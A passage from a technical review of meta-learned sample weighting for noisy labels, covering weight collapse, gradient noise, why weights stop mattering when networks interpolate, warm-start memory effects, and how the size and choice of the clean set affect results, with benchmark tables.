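The third example gains weight at first because its alignment of 1 is above the initial average of 0.67. Once the average passes 1, it loses weight until it has none. With α = 0.1 and β = 1, the whole process takes about 20 updates.

The total weight also falls, from 3 to 1.73. Summing the updates shows that the total changes in proportion to the unweighted average alignment minus the weighted average. This difference is negative once the weights favour well-aligned examples.

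Du and colleagues prove that the weights always collapse onto one example if the alignments stay constant and that example's alignment is higher than all the others. Its share of the total weight tends to 1 and every other share tends to 0, so the vector of shares approaches a one-hot vector. If weights can reach zero, the collapse finishes in finite time.

The collapse takes much longer if the weights have a positive minimum, because the other examples keep that minimum weight and the best example's weight has to outgrow theirs. The time for its share of the total weight to come within ε of 1 grows like 1/ε³, so halving ε multiplies that time by eight. Du, Li and Yang (2026), in *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss*, found the same suppression of most weights under a penalty objective for language models.

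### Why real weights stop short

Constant alignments are a strong assumption, and Du and colleagues give three reasons why real weights don't become one-hot. As the classifier fits the favoured example, that example's gradient shrinks and its alignment falls. The classifier also changes after every update of the weighting network, so the alignments change before the weights can converge. And the network gives similar weights to similar inputs, which makes it hard to put nearly all the weight on one example. The theorem also assumes a single fixed batch, whereas real training draws a new one at each step.

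Their measurements show a partial collapse. In batches of 64 or 256, the largest weight grew to between a twentieth and a quarter of the total, compared with 1/64 or 1/256 under equal weighting. The average weight and the effective batch size both fell during training. If one example in a batch of 64 holds a quarter of the weight, the effective batch size is at most 14 equally weighted examples, and smaller if the other weights are uneven.

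For very wide networks, Zhang and colleagues derive a different pattern, in which the weights of all correctly labelled examples rise to one early in training while those of mislabelled examples fall to zero.

Even ideal weights can give a low effective batch size, so a low value isn't always a fault. For the driving data, the ideal weights of 10 for genuine ambulances and about 0.92 for correctly labelled cars would give a batch of 100 an average effective size of about 55. In the MNIST test with 90% wrong labels, ideal weights would use only a tenth of the data. Meta-Weight-Net's weights on CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise lay between about 0.35 and 0.52, which keeps the effective batch size above 96% of the real one. These weights avoid collapse but don't remove many wrong labels.

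### Concentrated weights make the gradient noisy

Concentration also makes the weighting network harder to train. Its gradient varies from batch to batch, and Du and colleagues measure how much with the gradient signal-to-noise ratio:

‖average gradient‖² / average of ‖batch gradient − average gradient‖²

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.1, the noise in one batch's gradient has ten times the squared length of the signal. Averaging the gradients of ten independent batches would make the two equal. The weighting network's ratio was ten times lower than the classifier's both 20% and 60% of the way through training.

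The update for the weighting network's parameters φ shows how the effective batch size matters. It is

φ_new = φ + (αβ/S) Σ_i (a_i − ā) ∇_φ w_i

If the network ends in a sigmoid, as theirs does, then w_i = sigmoid(z_i) for some raw output z_i, and ∇_φ w_i equals w_i(1 − w_i)∇_φ z_i. The update becomes

φ_new = φ + αβ Σ_i p_i (1 − w_i)(a_i − ā) ∇_φ z_i

Each example now contributes in proportion to its share p_i. If a few examples hold most of the weight, they determine most of the update, and the next batch will have different ones. A useful example with a very low weight can do little to correct the mistake.

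The average ā adds more noise because it appears in every term. Suppose the example with the largest weight has an alignment of 3, and in the next batch it is replaced by one with an alignment of −2. If each holds a quarter of the weight, ā falls by 1.25, which can change the sign of many other terms. If each holds 1/64, ā falls by only about 0.08.

Du and colleagues put more emphasis on the falling total weight. They prove that, with positive probability, the gradient's sensitivity to the dominant weight is at least proportional to 1/S². But their bound keeps the typical size of ∇_φ w_i fixed as the weights shrink. With a sigmoid, ∇_φ w_i shrinks too and cancels one factor of 1/S, as the second formula shows. The concentration of the weights therefore probably matters more than their total.

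They conclude that larger batches should help. The theorem behind this gives only an upper bound on the signal-to-noise ratio, so larger batches raise the bound but not necessarily the ratio. The bound is also very loose. If the average weight stays the same, the bound grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the batch size, whereas ordinary averaging would make the ratio grow only in proportion to the batch size. Their measurements are better evidence, because the ratio did rise with larger batches.

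### Larger batches and better inputs

Du and colleagues combined larger batches with the hand-built features described earlier and tested this on four benchmarks whose training images differ from the test images in a known way. In the Waterbirds training set, every land bird has a forest background and every water bird is on water, whereas the clean and test sets mix the backgrounds evenly. PACS contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same classes, and each classifier is trained on one style and tested on another. Each PACS row below is labelled with the training style and averages the results over the other three.

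The best competing method trained a separate classifier on the clean set and discarded the 5% of training images whose labels had the lowest probability under that classifier. Figures are test accuracy in per cent.

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Best rival | Learned weights, batches of 64 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.13 | 78.07 | 81.82 | 81.64 | 81.81 |
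| CelebA | 78.52 | 84.30 | 80.27 | 84.68 | 85.01 |
| Texture | 24.44 | 27.47 | 28.33 | 27.81 | 29.38 |
| PACS, art paintings | 82.76 | 82.13 | 82.27 | 82.86 | 83.07 |
| PACS, cartoons | 85.23 | 85.54 | 86.02 | 86.79 | 86.79 |
| PACS, photographs | 60.08 | 61.58 | 64.40 | 67.32 | 71.16 |
| PACS, sketches | 76.62 | 76.96 | 73.62 | 77.66 | 79.06 |
| Average | 68.26 | 70.86 | 70.96 | 72.68 | 73.75 |

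With batches of 1,024, the method beat ordinary training by 5.49 percentage points on average and the best competing method by 2.89. Most of the gain over ordinary training came from Waterbirds and PACS photographs, where it was more than 11 points, while on art paintings it was 0.3 points.

The effect of batch size varied just as much. Waterbirds accuracy was the same with batches of 64 and 1,024, so the whole gain there came from something else, presumably the features. On PACS photographs, the larger batches added 6.8 points. On PACS sketches, batches of 64 gave lower accuracy than ordinary training.

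Neither remedy did much alone. Meta-Weight-Net, which uses only the loss and had batches of 64, averaged 68.84%. Using the loss with normalised weights and batches of 1,024 gave 69.85%, a gain of 1.0 point. Using the hand-built features with batches of 64 gave 70.96%, a gain of 2.1 points. The two remedies together gained 4.9 points. This makes sense if the features determine what the network can learn and the larger batches make the gradient clear enough to learn it.

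The result also held when the classifier was a vision transformer, though only on three of the benchmarks. Learned weights averaged 71.60%, compared with 69.97% for the best competing method and 66.30% for ordinary training. The competing method did better on CelebA, with 86.36% against 85.21% for learned weights.

Du and colleagues also tried estimating the ideal weights directly. They trained a classifier to distinguish training images from clean ones and converted its output into the density ratio ν/μ. This averaged 67.35%, slightly worse than ordinary training. They attribute this to limited overlap between the training and target images, which makes the estimated ratios erratic.

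We can't be sure how much the larger batches themselves improved the weights. Changing the batch size also changed the classifier's training, and Du and colleagues give only one result for ordinary training, so we can't tell how much of the improvement would have happened without any weights. They also did not report a baseline trained directly on the clean images, although Waterbirds has 1,439 of those and only 1,139 real training photographs.

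The datasets were also small. Waterbirds has 1,978 training images, including the computer-generated ones, so a batch of 1,024 contains more than half of them. The largest dataset, Texture, has 19,200. These experiments don't show whether a batch of 1,024 would be large enough for a dataset with millions of examples.

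## Do weights still matter when the network can fit every example?

In their analysis of collapsing weights, Ivanova and Ablin assumed that each choice of weights leads to exactly one trained classifier. Large networks usually violate this assumption because they have enough parameters to fit every training example, including the mislabelled ones, in many different ways. In that case, changing an example's weight from one positive value to another doesn't change which parameter settings are solutions.

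### All positive weights share the same solutions

Losses can't be negative, so the weighted training loss Σ_i w_i ℓ_i(θ) is at least zero, and it equals zero only if every example with a positive weight has zero loss. If all the weights are positive and some θ fits every example, the minimisers are therefore exactly the θ that fit every example. This holds whether the weights are all equal or the good examples have weights of 1,000 and the bad ones 0.001.

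When the network can fit every example, the same set of parameter settings θ*(w) minimises the weighted training loss for every positive w. The clean-set loss depends on the weights only through θ*(w), so one positive weighting can give a lower clean-set loss than another only if training with them reaches different members of that set.

The hypergradient also vanishes. When an example's loss is zero, it is at its minimum, so the example's gradient is zero. Its alignment with the clean gradient is then zero too, with or without the inverse Hessian. The hypergradient therefore cannot distinguish a mislabelled image from a correctly labelled one once the network has memorised both perfectly.

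A two-parameter model shows this. It predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ and trains on squared error. Example A has the input (1, 0) and the label 1. Example B has the input (1, 1) and the label 3, but its correct label is 1. Only θ = (1, 2) fits both. The clean set contains only B's input with its correct label, so the clean-set loss is (θ₁ + θ₂ − 1)²/2, which is 2 at θ = (1, 2).

The table gives the clean-set loss when training starts at (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1 and a weight of 1 on A.

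| Steps | Weight of 1 on B | Weight of 0.01 on B | Weight of 0 on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

A weight of 0.01 only delays the damage. After 100 steps it works almost as well as removing B, but after 10,000 steps it makes no difference.

### Where gradient descent ends up

If there are fewer examples than parameters, there are infinitely many solutions, and the starting point decides which one training reaches. For example, if we train the same model on B alone, every θ with θ₁ + θ₂ = 3 is a solution. The gradient always points along B's input, (1, 1), so training from (0, 0) ends at (1.5, 1.5), and training from (1, 0) ends at (2, 1). B's weight changes the length of the steps but not their direction, so it doesn't affect the endpoint.

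Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove that weights don't change the final solution for any linear model with squared error and linearly independent inputs. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training with equal weights.) As long as the training loss goes to zero, the model ends where ordinary training would have ended, even if the weights change at every step. This is because each update is a combination of the training inputs, so θ can only move within the space those inputs span and can reach only one solution.

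The result extends to very wide networks if the step size is small and the weights settle at positive values. The upper bound on the gap between the weighted and unweighted networks' predictions is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the width, so making the network 16 times as wide halves the bound.

### Classification never quite reaches zero loss

Classifiers usually minimise −log p, which gets close to zero but never reaches it. If a linear classifier can separate the classes, its parameters keep growing as training continues, but their direction settles on the maximum-margin one, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples.

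To see why the weights drop out, let m be an example's margin, the amount by which the score for its label exceeds the score for the other class. For large m the loss is about e^(−m), and a weight can be moved into the exponent:

w e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w))

A weight of 100 has the same effect as reducing the margin by log 100, or about 4.6. This matters a lot when margins are around 5 and very little when they are around 500.

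However, margins grow only logarithmically with the number of steps. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) shows that after t steps the direction differs from the maximum-margin one by at most a constant divided by log t. The sample weights affect only the constant, which is smaller when they favour the examples nearest the boundary. Halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to a million. Under this theorem, weights could therefore still matter a good deal in a training run of realistic length.

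Zhai and colleagues' version for classification also allows the weights to change during training, provided they stay above some positive minimum. It covers only linear models. Their argument for wide networks fails for classification because it requires the parameters to stay near their starting values.

### How quickly does the effect fade in practice?

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained an image network to tell cats from dogs on CIFAR-10, with class weights from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs there was no clear relationship between the two. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings agreed on a test image's label, compared with 78% of runs that differed only in their random starting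 point. The 82% figure uses majority votes over nine runs, which removes some randomness, but the weights clearly had little effect on the predictions.

Weighting also failed to correct class imbalance. When Byrd and Lipton removed some of the images from one class, the network's predictions shifted towards the larger class, and reducing that class's weight to match did not shift them back. The result held with 5% of the labels flipped, because the network could still fit every label.

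The time this took varied. BERT, which people usually fine-tune for three or four epochs, needed more than 100 before its predictions stabilised under the most extreme weights. These experiments gave each class a fixed weight, so they don't directly test weights adjusted during training using a clean set.

### What restores the effect

A weight of exactly zero removes an example from the training loss, so training no longer pushes the network to fit it. In *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning*, Xiao, Xuan and colleagues (2025) analyse the case where a language model can fit every training example. They call an example useful if some model with the lowest possible clean-set loss also fits it perfectly. The best solution of their bilevel problem gives weight only to useful examples.

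The weights come from a softmax function, which outputs zero only when its input is infinitely negative. The theory allows infinite inputs, so the harmful examples can get zero weight, but in a real run they would keep small positive weights, like the 0.01 in the table. The solution also leaves the useful examples' weights undetermined. Giving all the weight to a single useful example is also optimal, because the problem selects whichever model does best on the clean set from all those that fit that example.

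Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, also makes weights matter. Take one example with loss (θ − 1)²/2, weight w and a penalty μθ²/2. The minimum is at

θ = w / (w + μ)

With μ = 0.001, cutting the weight from 1 to 0.1 moves θ only from 0.999 to 0.990. With μ = 1, the same cut moves θ from 0.5 to 0.09. Strong convexity, which Ivanova and Ablin obtain from such a penalty, makes the solution unique but doesn't make it sensitive to the weights.

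Zhai and colleagues prove a general form of this result for wide networks. If the penalised network still gets its training loss below ε, its predictions differ from those of ordinary training by at most the order of √ε. For the sample weights to matter, the penalty therefore has to be strong enough to stop the network from fitting the data. Byrd and Lipton found that weight decay restored some of the sample weights' effect and dropout did not. They objected that the size of this effect then depends on an unrelated setting, the strength of the weight decay.

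Stopping early works because, as the table shows, a low-weight example takes longer to fit. It seems the most practical remedy for learned weights, because the clean set can also be used to decide when to stop. But it doesn't guarantee improvement. Zhai and colleagues cite benchmarks of real distribution shifts where reweighting methods rarely beat ordinary training even with early stopping, though most of those methods had no clean set to guide them.

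Another option is to change the loss. Wang (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attributes the problem to the exponential tail of the log loss and replaces that loss with one whose tail falls like a power of the margin, such as 1/m². A weight of 100 then has the same effect as dividing the margin by 10, so the weight still matters however large the margins become. With weighted examples, the new loss improved test accuracy by up to 9% over the log loss.

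### Cold starts, warm starts and memory

When there are many solutions, the result also depends on where each round of training begins. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022) compares cold start, which retrains θ from the same initial values after every change to the outer variables, with warm start, which continues from the previous θ. For a linear model with squared error, cold start finds the solution nearest the initial values, and warm start with full training finds the one nearest the previous θ.

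With a warm start, the model therefore depends on earlier weights as well as current ones. Suppose that a weighting rule alternates between putting all the weight on A and all of it on B, and that θ trains fully after each switch. Starting from (0, 0), θ moves to (1, 0), (2, 1), (1, 1), (1.5, 1.5) and so on towards (1, 2), which fits both examples. The model memorises B's wrong label although B has a weight of zero half the time. If the rule ends with all the weight on A, retraining from scratch with that weight gives (1, 0) instead.

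Ren and colleagues' rule recomputes an image's weight each time the image comes up. A mislabelled image that usually gets a weight of zero still changes θ whenever its weight is positive, so the network may eventually fit it.

Vicol and colleagues demonstrated the memory effect with dataset distillation, where the outer variables are a few artificial training images instead of sample weights. They learned one image and its label so that a linear classifier trained on them would do well on 10,000 MNIST digits. The table gives the accuracy in per cent on the original data. For the last row, they trained a new classifier on the final artificial images from the warm-started run.

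| Method | MNIST, 1 image | MNIST, 10 images | CIFAR-10, 1 image | CIFAR-10, 10 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | 30.7 | 89.1 | 17.6 | 46.9 |
| Warm start | 90.8 | 97.5 | 50.3 | 59.8 |
| Warm start, then retraining | 12.9 | 17.1 | 10.2 | 8.9 |

The warm-started classifier had learned from the whole sequence of images, and the final image alone was nearly useless. Vicol and colleagues found a similar effect when they used a validation set to tune a small network that alters the training images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on that same validation set was 59.30% with warm start and 11.12% after retraining. Some of the warm-start score probably came from information about the validation set reaching θ through the sequence of updates, which is why they warn that the score can overestimate performance.

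Sample weights can't create new images, so they can pass on less information, but Vicol and colleagues list sample reweighting among the problems with surplus parameters at both levels. Training a new model with the final sample weights tests whether they are good, which good accuracy in a warm-started run doesn't show.

### Choosing a solution before differentiating

*Select-then-differentiate*, by Masiha, Shen and colleagues (2026), handles multiple solutions by choosing the one with the lowest clean-set loss and computing the hypergradient there. They assume that the solutions form a smooth connected surface. If the best point on it is unique, the outer objective is differentiable, and the usual hypergradient formula holds with the Hessian's pseudoinverse in place of its inverse, which ignores the flat directions along the surface. If two points tie, a small change in the sample weights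 can switch the choice from one to the other, and the objective can have a kink.

The formula doesn't help in learning weights when the model fits every example. All the training gradients are zero on the surface of solutions, so the hypergradient is zero there too. The method can help only where there are many solutions but some training loss remains, for example because labels conflict.

Finding the best point on the solution surface is also hard. The algorithm generates N candidates and keeps the one with the lowest clean-set loss. The bound on that candidate's squared distance from the best point contains a term that shrinks like N^(−1/k), where k is the dimension of the surface. Halving that term takes 2^k times as many candidates, or about a million times as many for k = 20, and a large network's surface probably has far more dimensions than that.

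The experiments used only a few candidates. On MNIST with 80% of the labels corrupted, selecting among candidates raised average test accuracy over five runs from 64.5% to 66.1%, but the confidence intervals overlapped. GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, was trained on 1,000 clean examples and 9,000 whose answers had been replaced by a full stop. Selection raised the learned weight on the clean source from 0.930 to 0.962 and lowered the test loss from 2.454 to 2.437. Equal weights gave a test loss of 2.610.

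For larger models, Masiha and colleagues learned how much to sample from each of ten sources, then fine-tuned for one epoch on the resulting mixture. The table shows percentage accuracy on GSM8K (school maths problems) and MATH (competition problems).

| Model | GSM8K, one candidate | GSM8K, selection | MATH, one candidate | MATH, selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 73.77 | 74.85 | 30.49 | 30.86 |
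| Qwen-2-7B | 68.46 | 82.03 | 34.27 | 38.98 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.14 | 80.86 | 38.23 | 38.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.81 | 92.58 | 46.82 | 53.32 |

The gains are large on the two Qwen models and about a point or less on the other two. Every result comes from a single random seed. Because the final fine-tuning used only the learned mixture, the gains can't come from clean-set information stored in the parameters during the search.

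However, these runs don't show that choosing among inner solutions works, because each candidate was a single gradient step away from the current model, not a solution of the inner problem. The experiment tested something closer to taking several trial steps with different mini-batches and keeping the one that does best on the clean set.

### Which experiments met these conditions?

Franceschi and colleagues' MNIST test is the clearest case where weights should matter. A linear classifier on 784 pixels can't fit 5,000 images when half of them have random labels, so it has to fit some examples at the expense of others, and the weights determine which ones it favours.

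The CIFAR experiments are closer to the case where weights stop mattering, since Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed that image networks can memorise entirely random labels. Meta-Weight-Net's weights for mislabelled images stay positive, so short training probably protected it from memorising those labels. It overfitted in Zhang and colleagues' longer re-run, as the theory would predict. Ren and colleagues' rule sets some weights to exactly zero, which gives some protection as long as the same images keep getting zero.

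Imbalanced data with correct labels are a harder case for weighting, because the labels don't prevent the network from fitting every example and every class needs a positive weight. This may partly explain why Meta-Weight-Net's gains on such data were small.

Language models are usually much further from fitting every example. After one epoch of fine-tuning, the training loss is still substantial, and Byrd and Lipton's BERT result suggests that weights still have a strong effect then. Xiao and colleagues' assumption of a perfect fit also fails whenever two training examples have the same question but different answers, since no model can give both answers a probability of 1.

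## How much depends on the clean set?

Where the sample weights affect the classifier, the clean set determines the objective they are optimised for. Each weight update uses only the clean set's average gradient, so a small set can be enough, but an error in that gradient distorts every weight in the batch.

### A hundred images did as well as a thousand

Ren and colleagues varied the size of the clean set on CIFAR-10, with 40% of the data relabelled as a single class. With only 15 clean images across all ten classes, their reweighting method was about 2% less accurate than with larger sets, and its accuracy stopped improving beyond 100 images. Fine-tuning an ordinary classifier on the clean images did much worse with 15 images and caught up only at around 1,000.

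In fine-tuning, the model has to learn about the classes from the clean images. Reweighting uses those images only to set how much each training example counts, and the model learns about the classes from the training set. Ren and colleagues therefore describe the clean set as more of a regulariser than a source of data.

Their test was favourable, since all the errors fell in one class, and other tests show that the size of the clean set matters more. In *Maximising the Utility of Validation Sets for Imbalanced Noisy-label Meta-learning*, Hoang, Belagiannis and colleagues (2022) tested an earlier method called Distill, which learns weights and also replaces some labels, on CIFAR-10 with 40% flip noise. Going from one clean image per class to ten raised a small network's accuracy from 76.8% to 88.6%, but a large network's only from 93.2% to 94.9%.

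A very small clean set can also reduce accuracy. In *Learning to Select Pivotal Samples for Meta Re-weighting*, Wu, Stein and colleagues (2023) gave a Meta-Weight-Net-style algorithm 50 random clean images from CIFAR-10. With 60% uniform label noise, the algorithm reached 73.56% accuracy, compared with 77.74% for ordinary training. When the wrong labels in each class instead all went to a single other class, 50 clean images raised accuracy from 40.24% to 76.02%.

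The difference makes sense because, even with 60% uniform noise, "cat" is still by far the most common label for cat photographs. The training data already indicate the right answer, and the clean set adds little except its own sampling noise. In the second case, 60% of the cat photographs share the same wrong label, so the training data alone indicate the wrong answer and even 50 checked images are very useful.

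### The signal fades as the classifier learns

Even a good clean set gives less guidance as training goes on. The analysis of very wide networks by Zhang and colleagues explains why. They give each training example its own weight between 0 and 1, starting at 1/2, and the classifier sorts examples into two classes, labelled +1 and −1, using squared error. Write e for the prediction minus the label. Each step then changes example i's weight by about

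αβ e_i Σ_j K(x_i, x_j) e_j^clean

The sum runs over the m clean examples, and K measures how similar two inputs are for the network. Zhang and colleagues assume that K is above some positive number γ when two examples share a class and below −γ when they don't.

The predictions start at zero, so every error starts at +1 or −1. For a correctly labelled example, every term of the sum then pushes the weight up, and for a mislabelled one every term pushes it down. Training goes through three phases:

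1. Within 1 + 1/(αβmγ) steps, the weights of all correctly labelled examples reach 1 and those of all mislabelled examples reach 0.
2. The weights stay there while the classifier learns from the correct labels, and its errors on the clean set shrink.
3. Once those errors are about as small as α + d^(−1/4), where d is the network's width, the approximations in the formula matter as much as the signal. Nothing then guarantees that the mislabelled examples keep a weight of zero.

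In a test on two-class MNIST, the weights went through all three phases, and late in training the mislabelled examples' weights drifted slightly above zero. The theorem needs a small α, with β rising as α falls so that their product stays constant. It doesn't cover the log loss or more than two classes. (The first phase gets shorter as m grows only because the proof adds up the clean losses. With the usual average, m cancels.)

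The same fading occurs with the log loss. In the driving example, the mislabelled car had an alignment of −0.09 when the classifier gave clean cars a probability of 0.9 for the right class. If that probability rises to 0.999 and the mislabelled car's prediction stays the same, the alignment shrinks to −0.0009. Meta-Weight-Net changes φ very little when alignments are weak. Ren and colleagues' rule normalises the weights, so they stay full-sized but may be mostly noise.

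The signal from the clean images probably fades fastest when they are also in the training set, as in Ren and colleagues' set-up, because the classifier then fits them directly. If they are held out, the classifier still gets some of them wrong, and those images keep providing a signal.

### A substitute that doesn't fade

Zhang and colleagues' own weighting rule leaves out the errors and keeps the similarities. For each training image, it works as follows:

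1. Take the features from the classifier's last hidden layer and subtract the clean set's average features.
2. Compute the dot product with each clean image's features, and average these products for each class.
3. Subtract the second-highest class average from every product, so that on average only the most similar class stays positive.
4. Add the products for clean images with the same label. Subtract the others, multiplied by 1/(C − 1), where C is the number of classes.

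A positive total should raise the image's weight. Suppose an image of an ambulance has an average similarity of 0.8 to clean ambulances, 0.1 to clean vans and −0.2 to clean cars. Step 3 turns these into 0.7, 0 and −0.3. With one clean image per class, the total is 0.85 if the image is labelled "ambulance", −0.2 if it is labelled "van" and −0.65 if it is labelled "car". As printed, the paper's update subtracts this total from the weight, which would favour the wrong labels, so a new implementation should add it instead.

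The rule needs one matrix multiplication per batch and no second-order pass. With 2,000 clean images and 40% flip noise on CIFAR-100, it reached 73.2%, against 53.4% for Meta-Weight-Net at its best epoch. On CIFAR-10 the lead was only one or two points. A version that used the network's full gradients instead of the features scored within a point of these results, so the features, which take less compute, seem to be good enough.

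### Which images should people check?

Most experiments draw the clean set at random, but if people can check only 50 labels, it matters which 50. Wu and colleagues look for the images that would move the training weights the most. They want to maximise

Σ_j |Σ_i G_j · G_i^clean|

where j runs over the training examples, i runs over the chosen images, and G collects an example's gradients from several moments of an earlier training run. There are far too many possible sets to try them all. Wu and colleagues instead group training examples whose gradients point in similar directions and pick the example nearest the centre of each group.

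Gradients depend on labels, and nobody knows the true labels until the checking is done, so the method uses only the part of the gradient that comes from the classifier's predicted probabilities. One version uses the last layer and takes about three minutes to prepare the gradients, while the other samples five layers and takes 2.5 hours.

The table gives test accuracy in per cent with 60% of the labels wrong. The clean set had 50 images for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100, including a few random ones from a first training run. The researchers simulated the human checkers by restoring the original labels.

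| Data and noise | Ordinary training | Random clean set | Chosen by last layer | Chosen by sampled layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 77.74 | 73.56 | 80.15 | 80.36 |
| CIFAR-10, flip | 40.24 | 76.02 | 79.20 | 80.88 |
| CIFAR-100, uniform | 43.63 | 42.30 | 49.56 | 50.88 |
| CIFAR-100, flip | 27.15 | 45.33 | 50.60 | 53.14 |

Choosing the clean images instead of drawing them at random gained 3 to 9 points and removed the harm under uniform noise. Wu and colleagues also measured how often a correctly labelled image had a higher weight than a mislabelled one, using MNIST with 80% of the labels wrong. With random clean images, this happened 92% of the time overall but only 59% among the 1,000 images nearest the boundary between classes, where guessing would give 50%. Chosen images raised the figure near the boundary to 78% or 85%, depending on the version.

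The last-layer version's advantage over picking the images that the classifier was most certain about shrinks quickly as the clean set grows. With 20 clean images and 60% flip noise on CIFAR-10, the last-layer version scored 78.95% and the simpler method scored 66.15%. With 50 images, the two were almost equal, at 81.76% and 81.57%. On CIFAR-10 with real human labelling errors, every method improved only marginally on ordinary training.

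### Choosing without human checkers

Hoang and colleagues go further and rebuild the clean set from the noisy training data after every epoch, without anyone checking the labels. They start from images with a low loss, which are probably labelled correctly. Within each class, they pick candidates so that every other low-loss image aligns closely with at least one candidate. They then keep the few candidates whose features are most similar to the rest of the class, since a mislabelled image's features tend to differ from the others. All the comparisons use only the last layer, and the selection adds about 10% to the training time.

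Picking the images with the highest total alignment works badly because it favours images with large gradients, many of which are mislabelled, and it can pick them all from the same region. On CIFAR-10 with 40% flip noise, a small network reached 56.6% accuracy with this rule and 89.8% with the full method. The difference was smaller for a large network, which reached 91.0% with the rule and 94.2% with the full method.

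Hoang and colleagues built their method on Distill's training procedure, so comparing the two shows how much correct labels matter. Distill used randomly chosen images with correct labels, while Hoang and colleagues selected images automatically. With one image per class, the small network scored 86.8% with automatic selection and 76.8% with Distill. With ten images per class, the large network scored 94.2% with automatic selection and 94.9% with Distill. Informative images therefore seem to matter more than guaranteed labels when the set is tiny, but less when there are enough images to cover each class.

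### Hard examples make a better target

Jain, Suggala and Shenoy (2024), in *Improving Generalization via Meta-Learning on Hard Samples*, fill the clean set with difficult examples. Their simplest procedure trains an ordinary classifier, ranks the examples by margin (the probability of the labelled class minus the highest probability of any other class), and uses those with the lowest margins as the clean set. It then trains a second classifier on the rest with learned sample weights.

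They fine-tuned a vision transformer on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes:

| Clean set | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Easiest examples | 83.17 |
| Random examples | 83.87 |
| Hardest examples | 85.09 |
| None (ordinary training) | 84.11 |

Learned weights beat ordinary training here only when the clean set was made up of hard images. On nearly all their datasets, hard clean sets worked best, random ones came second and easy ones worked worst. Hoang and colleagues likewise found that choosing the images the classifier was most confident about did worse than choosing at random. One likely reason is that a classifier soon fits easy images, and their gradients then shrink to almost nothing, while the gradients of hard images take longer to shrink.

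Jain and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. With unlimited data and unrestricted weights, density-ratio weights make the training loss match the clean-set loss. So if the clean set holds the hardest tenth of the data, training minimises the loss on that tenth.

Choosing the examples with the lowest margins is risky when many labels are wrong, because most of those examples are then mislabelled. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their margin rule isn't competitive under very high label noise. On Clothing1M, though, the clean set of hard examples still helped.

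A clean set from a different distribution can work too. ImageNet-R contains drawings, paintings and sculptures of ImageNet objects. Jain and colleagues used part of it as the clean set for a classifier trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Accuracy rose from 46.1% to 49.1% on the rest of ImageNet-R and from 75.65% to 76.14% on ordinary photographs. Adding the same images to the training set instead gave 47.4% and 74.89%, so the images were more useful for setting the weights than as extra training data.

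### The weights inherit the clean set's gaps

That result is encouraging, but in general the weights steer the classifier towards whatever lowers the clean-set loss, and they don't account for anything missing from the clean set.

Suppose the clean set for the driving data contains only cars, and the classifier's features make an ambulance half as similar to a car as another car is. The clean cars have the error signal (0.1, −0.1) and the real ambulance has (−0.9, 0.9). The ambulance's alignment with the clean cars is 0.5 × (−0.18) = −0.09, so Ren and colleagues' rule gives it a weight of zero. The rule also correctly gives the mislabelled car a weight of zero. Correctly labelled cars have a positive alignment and keep all the weight. The classifier gradually stops recognising ambulances, while its loss on the clean set stays low.

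Wrong proportions in the clean set have a milder version of the same effect. Weighting by the density ratio makes the training data match the clean set's distribution, whether or not that matches the real world. If half the clean images are ambulances but only 10% of the vehicles in use are, the weights multiply the odds of "ambulance" by nine, so an image that should get a probability of 10% gets 50%.

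This problem doesn't show up on the CIFAR benchmarks because their test sets have equal numbers of every class, so a class-balanced clean set has the same proportions. The people running a project have to know the class proportions in the data their model will be used on, or at least which mistakes matter most to them. This is harder to determine than whether each label is right, and checking more labels doesn't help.

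### Random label errors do less damage than bias

Wrong labels in the clean set matter less if they are random. When 80% of the training labels were wrong, 20% to 45% of the images in Hoang and colleagues' automatically built clean sets were mislabelled late in training. Their method still scored 95.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.7% for Distill, which used a correctly labelled clean set. On CIFAR-100 it scored slightly lower than Distill, 74.7% against 75.5%.

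Ghosh and Lan (2021), in *Do We Really Need Gold Samples for Sample Weighting Under Label Noise?*, trained Meta-Weight-Net with a noisy set in place of the clean one. They changed only the loss on that set, replacing the log loss with a noise-robust one such as the mean absolute error. They report that this beat all existing methods that use no clean data and matched those that do.

A little algebra explains why this works. Let ℓ_k be the loss an image would have if its label were k, and let y be its true class. If a share ρ of the labels is replaced at random by one of the other C − 1 classes, the expected loss is

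(1 − ρC/(C − 1)) ℓ_y + (ρ/(C − 1)) Σ_k ℓ_k

For the mean absolute error, ℓ_k is 2(1 − p_k), where p_k is the predicted probability of class k. The probabilities sum to one, so the second term is a constant and has no gradient. The noisy set's average gradient therefore points in the same direction as the clean set's. With ten classes and 40% noise, it is 5/9 as long. A noisy set therefore needs at least three times as many images to give an equally reliable signal, but this is worthwhile because noisy images are free.

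With the log loss, the second term isn't constant. It is smallest when every class has the same probability, so the noisy set favours uncertain predictions. Networks train badly with the mean absolute error, but here it trains only the small weighting network, and the classifier can keep the log loss.

The argument depends on the correct label being more common than any wrong one. If 60% of a class's labels change to the same wrong class, predicting that wrong class gives the lowest expected error on the noisy set, so the set gives the weights the wrong target. In this case, Wu and colleagues gained 36 points by using 50 clean images. A noisy set also has the same class imbalance as the training data unless someone corrects it.

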